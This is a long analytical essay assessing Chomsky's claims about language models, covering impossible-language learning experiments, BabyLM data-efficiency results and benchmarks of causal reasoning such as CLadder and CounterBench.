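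Bowers and Mitchell argue that a random shuffle has no structure to learn, and that a fixed shuffle amounts to a separate random language for each sentence length, which would be hard for almost any learner. GPT-2 learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English, including one that Bowers and Mitchell devised. They also cite the mathematical "no free lunch" theorems, by which a learner that does well on one kind of data must do badly on another. On this view, GPT-2 was bound to fail on some languages, so only its successes with impossible languages are informative.

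They are right about the random shuffle. But the fixed shuffles can be undone, so GPT-2's trouble with them is a limit of GPT-2. The theorems also count against the essay's claim that these programs are "by design, unlimited in what they can 'learn'", since no learner is unlimited in that sense. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (Chemla and Nefdt, 2024) makes the same point as Hao, that any learner needs some preference to generalize beyond its examples.

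The linguist Tim Hunter raised a more specific objection in 2025, summarised in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025). Kallini and colleagues compared a language that places a marker next to the verb with one that places it four words away. These languages differ both in whether the rule counts words and in whether the marker is adjacent to the verb. Human languages have many dependencies between words that are far apart, as long as the distance follows from the structure of the sentence. GPT-2 may therefore have had trouble with the distance rather than the counting.

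It would be fairer to compare the four-word rule with one that puts the marker after the verb's whole object. In "They clean his very messy bookshelf", both rules put the marker at the end. In "They clean his bookshelf every Sunday", the structural rule puts it after "bookshelf" and the counting rule puts it after "Sunday". If networks learned the structural rule more easily, they would share a preference that Chomsky considers distinctive of humans. Hunter's own reanalysis does not settle whether they do. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, take the point seriously and ask which class of models could capture the difference.

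### More languages, less agreement

English might also be a special case. Yang and colleagues tested a range of languages in 2025 and found, according to Leivada and colleagues, that GPT-2 tends to learn real languages better than impossible ones, but not always. An impossible version of Italian had a slightly lower perplexity than real Italian.

The same year, Xu and colleagues tested models on languages with combinations of word orders that are rare or unknown but not impossible. The models learned some easily and struggled with others. Bowers and Mitchell quote Xu and colleagues' warning that noise in the altered texts might explain part or all of the difference. The study is also less relevant to Chomsky's essay, since nobody claims that universal grammar forbids everything unusual.

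The most direct challenge to Kallini and colleagues is *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), by Ziv, Lan and Chemla. They took Wikipedia text in Danish, English, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Russian, altered each language in six ways and trained GPT-2 from scratch on every version. This gave 54 comparisons between a real language and an impossible variant of it. The real language had the lower perplexity, averaged over training, in 28 of the 54, close to the 27 expected by chance (p = 0.892).

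They also asked whether the real languages as a group were easier for GPT-2 than the impossible ones, and again found no separation. Each language clustered with its own altered versions, and Russian and Italian were harder than every impossible variant of the other seven languages.

Within the even split, results varied by type of alteration. GPT-2 preferred the real language in eight of nine cases when the alteration swapped neighbouring tokens throughout the sentence, but in only two of nine when it reversed the sentence, and two of nine when it swapped just the first and third tokens. That last change leaves most of the sentence intact, so it added little difficulty for GPT-2. Without these last two alterations, the real language comes out ahead in 24 of 36 comparisons. Dropping tests after seeing their results is a poor basis for a conclusion, but the calculation shows how much the total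 depends on which alterations researchers pick.

Ziv and colleagues list several technical differences from the earlier study. They split text into tokens at spaces, used different training settings and left out a warm-up phase in which the network learns in small steps. They concede that such choices could reverse the result, but argue that a sound measure of how easy a language is to learn should not depend on them so heavily. This is a fair criticism of the whole method, because if the settings decide which language appears easier, perplexity curves from GPT-2 are weak evidence for either side.

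### Do larger models close the gap?

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and Chomsky made a prediction about better models in his e-mail. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2, which has a little over 0.1 billion parameters, with two newer families, Meta's Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (five sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion). They trained each model on altered versions of a collection of about 10 million words of English.

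Their main measure is the perplexity gap, the percentage by which perplexity on an impossible language exceeds perplexity on its control. Take the language that puts every other token first. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 30.28 on it and 23.24 on ordinary English, so the gap is

(30.28 − 23.24) / 23.24 = 0.303, or 30.3%

For the 3-billion-parameter Llama the figures are 5.06 and 4.40, a gap of 15.0%. The largest Qwen scored 2.72 and 2.47, which gives 10.1%. The same calculation for the other languages gives these gaps:

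| Impossible language | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every other token first | 30.3% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Reversal of part of the sentence | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Marker four words after the verb | 32.5% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

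The gap nearly closes for counting and for partial reversal. The gap for full reversal was already small in GPT-2 (1.1%), and both Llama models did very slightly better on full reversal than on the control. The fixed shuffle remains clearly harder even for the largest model. The gap for the random shuffle grows with model size within both newer families, probably because a better model gains more from English word order, which the shuffle destroys.

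These figures support Chomsky's prediction. From the smallest Qwen model to the largest, perplexity fell from 2.71 to 2.47 on English and from 3.30 to 2.89 on the fixed shuffle. It also fell on every other impossible language on which Jia and colleagues tested the Qwen models. They see their results as closer to the position of theorists such as Chomsky than to that of Kallini and colleagues.

The paper's title credits scale, which the data do not justify. The smallest Qwen has a sixth of the parameters of the larger Llama, yet its gap is smaller in every row of the table. On the marker language, the gap is 1.9% for a Qwen with 3 billion parameters and 13.2% for a Llama of the same size. Something other than size must account for much of the difference.

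Prior training is an obvious possible explanation. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned larger models that had already been trained, Llama on about 9 trillion tokens of text and Qwen on 18 trillion. They do not say whether their GPT-2 was also pretrained. A model already trained on English only has to learn how the English was altered, much as an adult can learn to read English backwards faster than a baby can learn any language. This is close to what Chomsky meant by learning a language as a puzzle.

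Prior training could also distort the comparison in the opposite direction. A pretrained model has had long practice with ordinary word order, so the remaining gaps may reflect that practice rather than a built-in preference for human languages. A cleaner experiment would train large and small models from scratch on each language, with the same amount of text. That would be expensive, which is presumably why researchers have mostly trained GPT-2 models this way.

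Jia and colleagues argue that the gaps shrink because larger models rely less on grammar and more on what they call semantic coherence, the ease with which a language's structure conveys meaning. To test this, they disabled or disturbed one layer of a model at a time, which generally damaged the predictions of larger models less. This is evidence that larger models are more robust, but a model can be robust without relying on meaning. Semantic coherence also does little to explain the results. Jia and colleagues place the fixed shuffle and the counted marker at the same level of coherence because both can be undone, but their gaps in the largest model are 17.0% and 1.2%.

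### What people can learn

Far fewer experiments have tested the human side of Chomsky's comparison. Researchers cannot raise a child on an impossible language, an experiment Kallini and Potts call deeply unethical. Experiments with adults are short, and the participants already speak at least one real language.

The best-known evidence comes from brain scans. In a study published in 2003, Musso, Moro and colleagues taught people real and invented rules of a foreign language. The real rules depended on sentence structure, while the invented ones depended on counting words, for example to put a negative word at a fixed position in the sentence. According to Chemla and Nefdt, blood flow in part of Broca's area, a brain region involved in grammar, rose when people applied the structural rules and fell when they applied the counting rules.

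*Large language models are not about natural language* (Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, 2025) takes this as proof that the human brain distinguishes possible from impossible languages, and contrasts the brain with language models, which readily pick up regularities in word order. Moro also worked on the scanning study. The scans are good evidence that people process the two kinds of rule differently, but the participants were applying the invented rules in the scanner, so the scans are not evidence that people cannot learn them. Chemla and Nefdt similarly point out that such experiments do not rule out people learning rules based on word order.

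In 1993, Smith and colleagues taught an invented language called Epun to Christopher, a man with an exceptional gift for languages and limited abilities in other areas. Neither he nor the comparison groups learned the rules that ignored sentence structure. But Christopher also had difficulty with some rules that respected sentence structure and broke other principles of the theory. The study therefore supports the idea that there are limits on the languages people can learn, but it doesn't establish where those limits are.

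That uncertainty affects the experiments on models too, because linguists have no agreed definition of an impossible language. Moro defines it as one in which word position rigidly determines which words depend on which. Ziv and colleagues include any language that violates inborn biases specific to language. Kallini and colleagues avoid a definition and arrange their languages on a scale from less to more impossible. Leivada and colleagues object that impossibility does not come in degrees, and that nobody has explained why one jumbled sentence should count as more impossible than another.

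The choice matters most for reversal, which Bowers and Mitchell count among the models' successes with impossible languages. Reversing a whole English sentence keeps its phrases together but puts them in mirror order. Kallini and colleagues say that such a language may look syntactically plausible, and Ziv and colleagues accept that it does not directly conflict with hierarchical structure. Both studies call it impossible because it upsets the relation between pronouns and the nouns they refer to. A learner that looked for phrases, as children supposedly do, might still learn most of reversed English quite easily, so a model's success with it only weakly supports Chomsky. Counting rules are a better test because they are simple and Chomsky's theory clearly excludes them.

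### What the results mean for linguistics

Bowers and Mitchell argue that if language models learn counting rules as easily as natural ones, that would rule them out as models of human learning, just as one clear counterexample refutes a theory. They add that the models need far more language than a child hears. Bolhuis and colleagues go further and call large language models useless for linguistics.

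In reply, Kallini and Potts treat language models as research instruments, so a mismatch with humans is as useful as a match. Researchers could train models on pairs of possible and impossible languages, identify the preferences behind the results, then change the design and try again. For example, many current models have, in effect, perfect memory for long texts. Weakening that memory might strengthen their preference for keeping related words close together and make them more like people.

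This partly answers the analogy in Chomsky's e-mail. A physical theory that permits everything is worthless because it is meant to rule out what cannot happen. A language model is not a theory of what humans can learn, so it cannot fail in that way. Researchers can still use it to find out what a learner of a known design does with a given text, as Futrell and Mahowald also argue in their wider defence of such work. But they can infer little about children from a model used this way until someone has established which of its parts correspond to something in the human mind, and Kallini and Potts acknowledge that this is the hard part.

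Chemla and Nefdt doubt that either outcome would settle much. Engineers have tried many network designs and kept the ones that handled human language best. If the resulting models learn English more easily than shuffled English, this selection may be the reason, and the result would not show that children can learn language without inborn help. The objection weakens the strongest conclusion people might draw from Kallini and colleagues' work. It does not defend Chomsky's claim that the models learn possible and impossible languages with equal facility, because that claim is about what the models do, whatever the reason.

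They also describe how researchers can search for strings of tokens that make a model complete a sentence correctly. Some of the best strings are gibberish to any human. For example, a few meaningless tokens before a country's name may get the model to name the capital more reliably than "The capital city of" does. A model trained only on English has then also learned a code that no child would acquire. This supports Chomsky's view that the models differ from people, and it avoids the problem of choosing the right shuffle.

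### Learning a language and recognising it as impossible

The essay treats being unable to learn impossible languages and being able to recognize them as impossible as the same ability. It says that the programs cannot state what could not be the case, and its example is that they learn impossible languages easily. But an infant who failed to learn a counting language would not know that the language was impossible. Linguists had to work that out by comparing languages and building theories. And someone who had mastered a counting language as a puzzle could still explain why no child would acquire it.

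Leivada and colleagues tested whether a model's probabilities distinguish ungrammatical sentences as a special category. They started from 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water," and changed the ending of each. "Water cold" breaks a rule of English grammar, "cold tears" is grammatical but odd, and "cold laptops" is grammatical but makes no sense. For comparison, "cold beer" is grammatical and makes sense. They gave the sentences to eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and measured how much each change raised the surprisal.

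All eight models gave lower probabilities to the sentences with something wrong than to the harmless ones. But in seven of them, ungrammatical sentences did not differ significantly from merely odd ones in surprisal, which rises as probability falls. In the eighth, the odd sentences had higher surprisal. The nonsensical sentences had the highest surprisal in every model. A low probability therefore shows that a sentence is unusual, but not in what way.

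This is a sensible warning against using probability as a test for grammar, and it applies to some of the studies that support the models. The result is not evidence that the models lack the distinction, because a sentence's probability depends on many things besides grammar. The experiment also used only one kind of grammatical error, an adjective after its noun. That order is normal in Spanish, and Leivada and colleagues acknowledge that their multilingual models may have been trained on Spanish text that uses it.

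Asking a chatbot directly whether a language is possible would be a different test. Futrell and Mahowald suggest that a model may use an entirely different system to answer questions about grammar than to write ordinary text. A chatbot trained on linguists' writings might well explain why a rule that counts words is impossible, even if its network could easily have learned that rule. To test this fairly, researchers would have to describe new languages to the chatbot and ask it to sort those humans could acquire from those they could not, which none of the experiments above did.

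### Equal facility on the three readings

If the claim is about ChatGPT itself, it was never established. Testing it would have meant retraining ChatGPT's underlying network from scratch on impossible languages, but Chomsky and his co-authors relied instead on a study of older and much smaller networks. The closest later evidence, from GPT-2, is mixed. GPT-2 did markedly worse on the fixed shuffles in the study by Kallini and colleagues than on unaltered text, but about as well on many of the variants that Ziv and colleagues made.

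On the in-principle reading, "equal facility" is false as a claim about all impossible languages, because GPT-2 has difficulty learning fixed shuffles. The results for reversal, and perhaps those for counting, fit a narrower claim, that machine learning can produce systems that learn some impossible languages as easily as possible ones. But the narrower claim does not support the word "irremediable" in Chomsky's e-mail. If the ease with which a network learns different languages depends on its design and training, engineers may be able to make its learning more like that of humans. Experiments on a few existing designs cannot rule this out.

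The claim is best supported when read as a claim about whether models are human-like. Models can learn rules that count words, which children cannot acquire according to Chomsky's theory, and they respond to strings that mean nothing to people. The size of the difference is uncertain because no experiment described here has used the same materials to test both models and people on a counting rule and a structural rule that spans the same distance.

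## Learning from as little language as a child hears

The essay contrasts a child's "minuscule data" with ChatGPT's "hundreds of terabytes." This claim is easier to check than the essay's other claims about language, because it can be tested partly by counting words.

In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) cite three estimates of how many words a child has heard by age five: 15 to 55 million, 10 to 35 million, and 6 to 60 million. Fifty million is therefore a generous round figure.

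Developers train current models on trillions of words, as Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon note in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). Qwen2.5, one of the model families in the experiments on impossible languages, learned from 18 trillion tokens. An English token averages roughly three quarters of a word, which gives

18 trillion × 0.75 = 13.5 trillion words

13.5 trillion / 50 million = 270,000

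A child who hears ten million words a year would need more than a million years to hear that much. Llama 3.2 was trained on 9 trillion tokens, about 135,000 times what a five-year-old has heard. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, a paper on the first in a series of competitions to train small models, gives an older, lower estimate of 1,000 to 10,000 times what a child needs.

The essay's figure of "hundreds of terabytes" was probably too high. Qwen2.5, a newer model than the ChatGPT discussed in the essay, was trained on about 72 terabytes of text, assuming about four bytes per token. The authors may have meant unfiltered data. But the contrast with a child would hold even with a much smaller number, since a single terabyte contains over 3,000 times as many words as a child hears in five years.

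A large part of this text teaches things other than grammar. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) points out that young adults pass the American law-school entrance test without reading anything like a model's training text. That comparison is fair for general knowledge, but the test requires more than grammar, since a five-year-old who speaks well could not pass it. Bazin and colleagues find that models do much of their grammar learning within the first ten million words. The ratio of 270,000 therefore overstates how much text a network needs for syntax alone. Training networks on less text is the way to find out how much they do need.

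### The missing evidence

The argument from the poverty of the stimulus applies to many constructions besides the yes/no questions that Chomsky made famous. Much of the research on language models concerns questions with "who" and "what". In "What did the girl eat?", the question word has moved to the front and left a gap after "eat", where the food would normally be named. The gap can be far from the question word, as in "What did the girl say the boy ate?", but it cannot be anywhere. English speakers accept "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" but reject "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" Linguists call a phrase like "after seeing Jack" an island because a question word cannot move out of it.

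Applied to islands, the version of the argument that Yang, Bisazza and colleagues set out has five steps:

1. A child has to choose between possible rules. On one rule, a gap may occur anywhere. On another, it may occur anywhere except inside an island.
2. What the child hears does not settle the choice. Correct questions fit both rules, and parents do not explain what is wrong with the question about trusting Jack.
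3. Children settle on the right rule anyway, and are sensitive to some islands from about the age of three.
4. It is not obvious how a general-purpose learner could do this from the same input.
5. Children must therefore have inborn biases that are specific to language.

Step 4 is the weakest. A learner that works with probabilities can treat silence as evidence. Suppose that, if gaps were allowed in islands, one question in 10,000 would have one. The chance of hearing none in 100,000 questions would then be

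(1 − 1/10,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.00005

so the learner would have good reason to prefer the stricter rule. Language models learn in much this way, since training lowers the probability of whatever does not occur. A defender of Chomsky can answer that most perfectly good sentences never occur either, so the learner needs some idea of which absences matter. The dispute is then about whether that idea has to be specific to language.

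Step 2 is also less secure for yes/no questions than people often assume. Sentences that would show a child the right rule are rare. They make up under 0.1% of speech to children in one count and 0.22% of the mixed text that Yang, Bisazza and colleagues assembled. But if sentences average ten words, 0.22% of a 50-million-word collection is about 11,000 sentences. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) reports a 2011 reply that this construction was only meant to illustrate the argument for the general public.

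The language children hear also has useful patterns that the argument tends to leave out. In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) examined 186 languages and found that small grammatical words, such as "the" and "of" in English, are very frequent, appear in predictable structures and tend to mark the edges of phrases. They also found that networks trained on English text with these patterns disrupted generally did worse on grammar tests. This doesn't show that children use the same cues, but it makes "impoverished" a less apt description of what they hear.

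### What networks learn from 10 or 100 million words

Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has in effect tested the argument, though not always intentionally. Entrants train a model on no more than 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. The organisers supply a collection of text that includes transcripts of speech to children, children's stories and film subtitles. Since 2025 they have also limited the total number of words a model can read during training, counting repeats, to 100 million in the first track and one billion in the second.

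The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, has the best score in the survey by Bazin and colleagues. It learned both to predict the next word and to fill in blanks, and it picked the right sentence in 81% of pairs after training on 10 million words and in 86% after 100 million. Individual people score a little under 90%, and the human raters' combined judgment scores 96%.

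A network without built-in rules of grammar can thus come close to an individual adult on a broad test after training on as much text as a child might encounter. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries matched a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP. But part of BLiMP is easy enough that a simple n-gram model does fairly well on it, as Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2026). GPT-BERT's training text was also not much like what a child hears, since only about a tenth of it was speech to children.

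Progress since then has been uneven. The latest official winners, announced in November 2025, were AMLM-Hard-Decay in the 10-million-word track, which averaged 58.3 over the language tasks, and Simple Diffusion in the 100-million-word track, which averaged 58.4. The organisers had also retrained GPT-BERT for comparison. AMLM-Hard-Decay beat GPT-BERT's best score of 57.3 in the smaller track, but Simple Diffusion fell well short of GPT-BERT's 63.0 in the larger one. Two other models won separate awards for resemblance to people, based on measures such as reading times and the order in which children learn words.

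The figures available for 2026 come from public leaderboards. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that a model built by their automated research system led the 10-million-word track on 8 September with an overall score of 42.25, ahead of the closest outside entry at 41.80. The overall score averages nine measures, so it is not a percentage of English learned. The leading entries scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP, and did about as well as guessing on a test of everyday physical knowledge. In the 100-million-word track, the best English BLiMP score on 6 May was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

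One successful technique makes such results harder to interpret. Edman and Fraser (2026) trained their model in *Qwenfant* on text that a large language model had summarised and translated, and it led the multilingual track when they submitted it. Training on such text is a sensible way to make a better small model, but the result is poor evidence about children, because the model that prepared the text had already learned from far more language than any child hears.

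### The constructions in dispute

The argument concerns constructions for which children seem to have too little evidence, so broad grammar tests do not settle it. Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy studied the link between a question word and its gap. A model has learned this link if it predicts a gap after "what" and none without it. To learn islands, the phrases in which such a gap is not allowed, it must stop predicting the gap inside them. Futrell and Mahowald cite this work as evidence that networks learn real grammatical structure, and Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, who include Wilcox, describe the results on islands as largely positive. The positive results they describe come from models trained on large text collections, so they are evidence that a general-purpose learner can acquire islands, but not that it can do so from as little language as a child hears.

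Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir objected that the models miss the exceptions. English allows a gap inside an island if there is another outside it. "Which report did you file without reading?" has gaps after "file" and "reading". The second, called a parasitic gap, is acceptable only because of the first. Similarly, "Which book did Mary buy and John read?" needs a gap in both halves. A learner that had only noticed that gaps are rare in certain places would get such sentences wrong.

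Bazin and colleagues report that networks trained on about ten million words of children's conversations scored barely above chance on both constructions. This is a strong objection to the claim that models have already refuted Chomsky's argument, but a weaker defence of universal grammar, because one or two network designs can fail for reasons other than lacking it.

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues trained GPT-2-type networks, among others, to compare several disputed constructions under the same conditions. They used collections of 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. About three quarters of the text in the smaller collections was transcribed speech. Their test has 500 minimal pairs for each of nine patterns, in four groups: islands, yes/no questions, reflexives ("The boy said the girl likes herself", not "himself") and "wanna" ("When do you wanna laugh?", but not "Who do you wanna laugh?").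 The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the network preferred the right sentence. Guessing would score 50.

| Construction | 10 million words | 50 million | 100 million | Original GPT-2 | Children aged about 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 67.9 | 76.2 | 81.5 | 95.1 | 78 and 92.5 (two types) |
| Yes/no questions | 55.0 | 54.1 | 51.9 | 78.7 | 80 |
| Reflexives | 53.4 | 62.1 | 73.1 | 77.5 | 89.4 |
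| "Wanna" | 64.9 | 75.2 | 92.1 | 43.6 | no comparable figure |

The children's scores come from older studies in which they spoke or acted out sentences, so small differences between their scores and the models' mean little. But the networks learned nothing more about yes/no questions when their training text grew from 10 to 100 million words, while children in the cited study improved from 38% to 80% in about two years.

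Yang, Bisazza and colleagues also trained networks on text without the sentences that most directly reveal the right rules. With 10 million words, these networks still scored above chance on all four groups. The researchers infer that indirect evidence can teach some structure and that inborn syntax is not the only possible route to it. Bazin and colleagues, discussing the same study, say that the networks hardly beat chance on questions and that models have not refuted the argument. Both descriptions are accurate. A score of 55.7% over thousands of trials is too high to be luck, but the same score would not show that a child knew the rule.

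### What children have besides words

A common reply to the essay is that comparing word counts is unfair to the models, because a network starts from random numbers while a child starts with a brain shaped by evolution. On this view, part of a model's training should be compared to human evolution rather than to a child's learning.

This reply is partly right, but Chomsky was himself arguing that children have an inborn head start. People who make the reply therefore agree with him about children and dispute how much it matters that the models need so much text. They may still disagree with him about whether the head start is specific to language. Evolution also cannot have passed down anything like a model's training data, because the human genome would fit into less than a gigabyte. At most, evolution can have supplied a better way of learning.

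Attempts to build such a head start into networks have had limited success. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues tried training networks on nested brackets first, steering them towards phrase structure, and giving them a short memory that lengthened over time. These changes often improved general grammar scores but did not consistently help with the disputed constructions. Bowers and Mitchell mention another attempt that they think did little to reduce the amount of data models need. They conclude that current models learn the way we would expect learners without human biases to learn.

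Another reply is that children get more than words. They see what people are talking about, follow gestures and have conversations with people who respond to them. A child who hears "cup" while reaching for one gets information that a transcript leaves out, so a word count understates the child's experience. But blind children also learn to talk, so sight cannot be essential.

The BabyLM organisers tried adding some of this experience to the training. In 2025, the only entry trained on images as well as text did worse than the organisers' own models. In a track where small models learned from a larger model's feedback, the winner scored 54.4 on the language tasks, while the winner that had only text scored 58.4. Captioned pictures and automatic feedback are poor substitutes for what a child experiences, so these results are only weak evidence of how much that experience helps children learn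 language.

### A cost or a limit

Chomsky and his co-authors were right that ChatGPT, as a product, needed vastly more text than a child, even if they overstated the number of terabytes. Their claim is stronger still if it is about how human-like the networks are. The networks still lag behind children on yes/no questions and reflexives after training on more words than a five-year-old has heard, and many of them were trained on the same text up to ten times. Bazin and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from training on speech to children instead of encyclopedia articles, which would be surprising if the networks learned as children do.

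Whether a machine could in principle learn a language from as few words as a child hears remains an open question. No model trained on that little text has matched children on all the disputed constructions, but researchers have tried only a small range of designs over a few years. GPT-BERT's results on ordinary grammar are a reason not to assume that machine learning always needs trillions of words.

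Even if it did, that would not restrict what a trained model can do, since a company with enough money can pay for more text. The original GPT-2 learned from 40 gigabytes of text, perhaps 130 times what a child hears by age five, and scored 78.7% on the yes/no questions that smaller related models failed. GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on all nine patterns.

Models' need for large amounts of text limits what they can learn where that text does not exist. GPT-2 did worse than chance on "wanna", probably because its training text was mostly written English, which seldom uses the word. Futrell and Mahowald note that language models work best in English and other languages with enormous amounts of text online. A child can learn a language that has only a few thousand speakers and no books, but a model trained the way models are today would have very little to learn it from.

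## Explaining why things happen

The essay uses a falling apple to distinguish explanation from description and prediction. To explain the fall, a speaker must make claims about cases that never happened: any such object would fall, and this one would not have fallen without gravity. Chomsky and his colleagues wrote of such explanation, "That is thinking." In their view, machine learning does not explain events because it "does not posit any causal mechanisms or physical laws".

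### Three levels of causal question

Researchers who study causation usually use slightly different categories, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Association questions are about what tends to occur together, intervention questions are about what would happen if someone acted, and counterfactual questions are about "an alternative world conditioned on the actual world", as *TRACE* (2026) puts it. In this scheme, the essay's example of a prediction, that the apple will fall if the hand opens, goes beyond association because opening a hand is an action.

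An invented example shows how the three differ. A hospital has 200 patients, half mildly ill and half severely ill, and its doctors give a new drug mostly to the severely ill.

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Severe | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All | 58 of 100 (58%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

Patients who took the drug recovered less often, 58% against 72%. That is the association, and it makes the drug look harmful. But suppose that severity was the only thing guiding the doctors' choice. If they now gave the drug to everyone, the expected recovery rate would be

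(90% + 50%) / 2 = 70%

and if they gave it to nobody, it would be

(80% + 40%) / 2 = 60%

so the drug helps.

Now take Anna, who was mildly ill, took the drug and recovered. Would she have recovered without it? Out of 100 patients like her, 90 recover with the drug and 80 without, so between 70 and 80 would recover either way. Her chance of having recovered anyway is between 70/90 (78%) and 80/90 (89%). Even a perfect drug trial could not narrow that range without an assumption about how the drug works. If we assume it never prevents a recovery, for example, the answer is 89%.

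*RAudit* (2026) cites a more general theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues, which shows that data about associations are not enough to answer questions about interventions, and that data about interventions are not enough to answer counterfactual questions. This is a better argument for the essay's claim than any in the essay. A program that learns only which things go together needs information from elsewhere to explain why they do.

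But language models get such help from their training text. It includes drug trials, repair manuals and physics textbooks, in which people report what happened when they intervened and give their reasons. The theorem does not rule out learning about causes from people who already know about them.

### What a chatbot's answer could prove

The essay does not report that anyone asked ChatGPT the apple question. Terry Sejnowski, a neuroscientist and machine-learning researcher, criticised the essay's remarks about apples and gravity on a mailing list. Marcus, who took part in the discussion, agreed with Sejnowski that the remarks were anecdotal but said Sejnowski's own examples were no better. Aaronson added to his post that Microsoft's Bing chatbot did "a perfectly serviceable job at refuting Chomsky's points". One of his readers posted a critique by ChatGPT, which included the claim that AI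 models can explain their predictions.

A fluent answer about the apple would have been weak evidence of understanding. So many books explain why apples fall that a program could produce the essay's counterfactual by continuing familiar text. Marcus compared such successes to a broken clock, which is right twice a day without measuring time. He also cited Minerva, a model that handled two-digit arithmetic but failed at four-digit multiplication. He took this as a sign that the model was matching stored examples.

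Single failures are also weak evidence. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, reported on the same list that ChatGPT had said the rear left side of a cat has four legs. A young man with a learning disability had given him the same answer, and Hinton did not think the mistake proved that either of them understood nothing. Tom Dietterich, another machine-learning researcher, thought ChatGPT was competent in separate areas that general causal models could connect. He asked how anyone could test whether a system had learned such models.

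### Formal tests and their shortcuts

The best-known attempt is CLadder, a program released in 2023 that generates yes-or-no causal questions at all three of Pearl's levels. For each question, it creates a situation, supplies the probabilities and computes the right answer. Because it can produce new questions, a model cannot have memorised them.

Clarke, Karn and colleagues generated 9,866 fresh CLadder questions for *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) and gave them to old and new models. They also trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, using only surface features of each question, such as its length, the first two probabilities and whether it contained words like "increase". The table shows some of their results, including some from a separate set of 1,200 counterfactual questions from *CounterBench* (2025). Guessing would score about 50%.

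| | All CLadder questions | CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals | CounterBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 55.5% | 52.1% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.6% | 69.9% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 70.1% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 94.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5% | 93.4% | 52.1% |
| Random forest | 86.8% | 48.6% | 79.1% |

The random forest beat every model that did not use reasoning, so the first column alone is weak evidence that models learned causal reasoning between 2023 and 2026. Many CLadder questions have giveaways. When a question asks whether a treatment raises the chance of a result, comparing the first two probabilities usually gives the answer. When a question is about one well-known statistical trap, the answer depends only on whether the question contains "not".

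Language models may have learned these patterns from CLadder questions, which have been on the web since 2023. Clarke and colleagues trained four smaller models on 16,000 CLadder examples, which raised their scores from between 52% and 64% to above 94%. They also deleted information needed for a correct solution from the questions. Removing the background and the description of what causes what lowered the accuracy of five leading models by at most 4.2 percentage points. When some or all of the probabilities were deleted, the models still scored between 61% and 71%.

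Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely rely on shortcuts learned from CLadder data. This is a serious concern about the test, but their own figures count against the conclusion. The forest did no better than guessing on deterministic counterfactuals, where the rules leave nothing to chance (would the lamp have stayed dark if one of its two switches had been off?). GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 94% of them right. It may have used a shortcut too subtle for the forest to find, but the known shortcuts cannot explain that score. Some of the models' success without the probabilities could also come from general knowledge, because the stories concern familiar things and an informed guess would be right more often than chance.

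The CounterBench scores are harder to interpret. Leading models scored at chance, but a model should do better than that if it reasons soundly about counterfactuals, or if it has learned the forest's shortcuts, which carried over well enough to score 79.1%. Clarke and colleagues note that the leading models cannot be using the same features as the forest. Clarke and colleagues also asked for one-word answers, which may have hurt the scores, though a reasoning model can still think before it answers. *CounterBench* reports that guiding models through the problems step by step, with backtracking, improved their results considerably. Until someone explains the chance scores, they remain the best evidence against reliable causal reasoning in current models.

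Further training can raise scores on other formal tests too. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) reports that a model's score on one such test rose from 27.2% to 93.5% after reinforcement learning. Clarke and colleagues point out that the study did not check whether the model had learned to reason or only to do well on the test.

### Questions without an answer key

People also ask what-if questions outside formal puzzles, such as "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 of these questions about science, history and society. GPT-5.4 graded the answers in two ways. It mapped the causes and effects in each answer and checked whether the text supported each link. It then graded the answer against a list of requirements, such as staying true to the premise and covering the main mechanisms.

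GPT-5.5 had the highest average score, 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. The links in GPT-5.5's answers scored higher on science (72.8) than on history and society (57.4). Other faults included gaps in causal chains and "premise drift", where an answer slips back into describing the real world. The scores measure quality, so 64.6 does not mean that a third of the answers were wrong. GPT-5.4 may also have scored GPT-5.5 too generously because the two models are closely related. It drew the maps as well as checking them, so it may have introduced some of the broken links itself.

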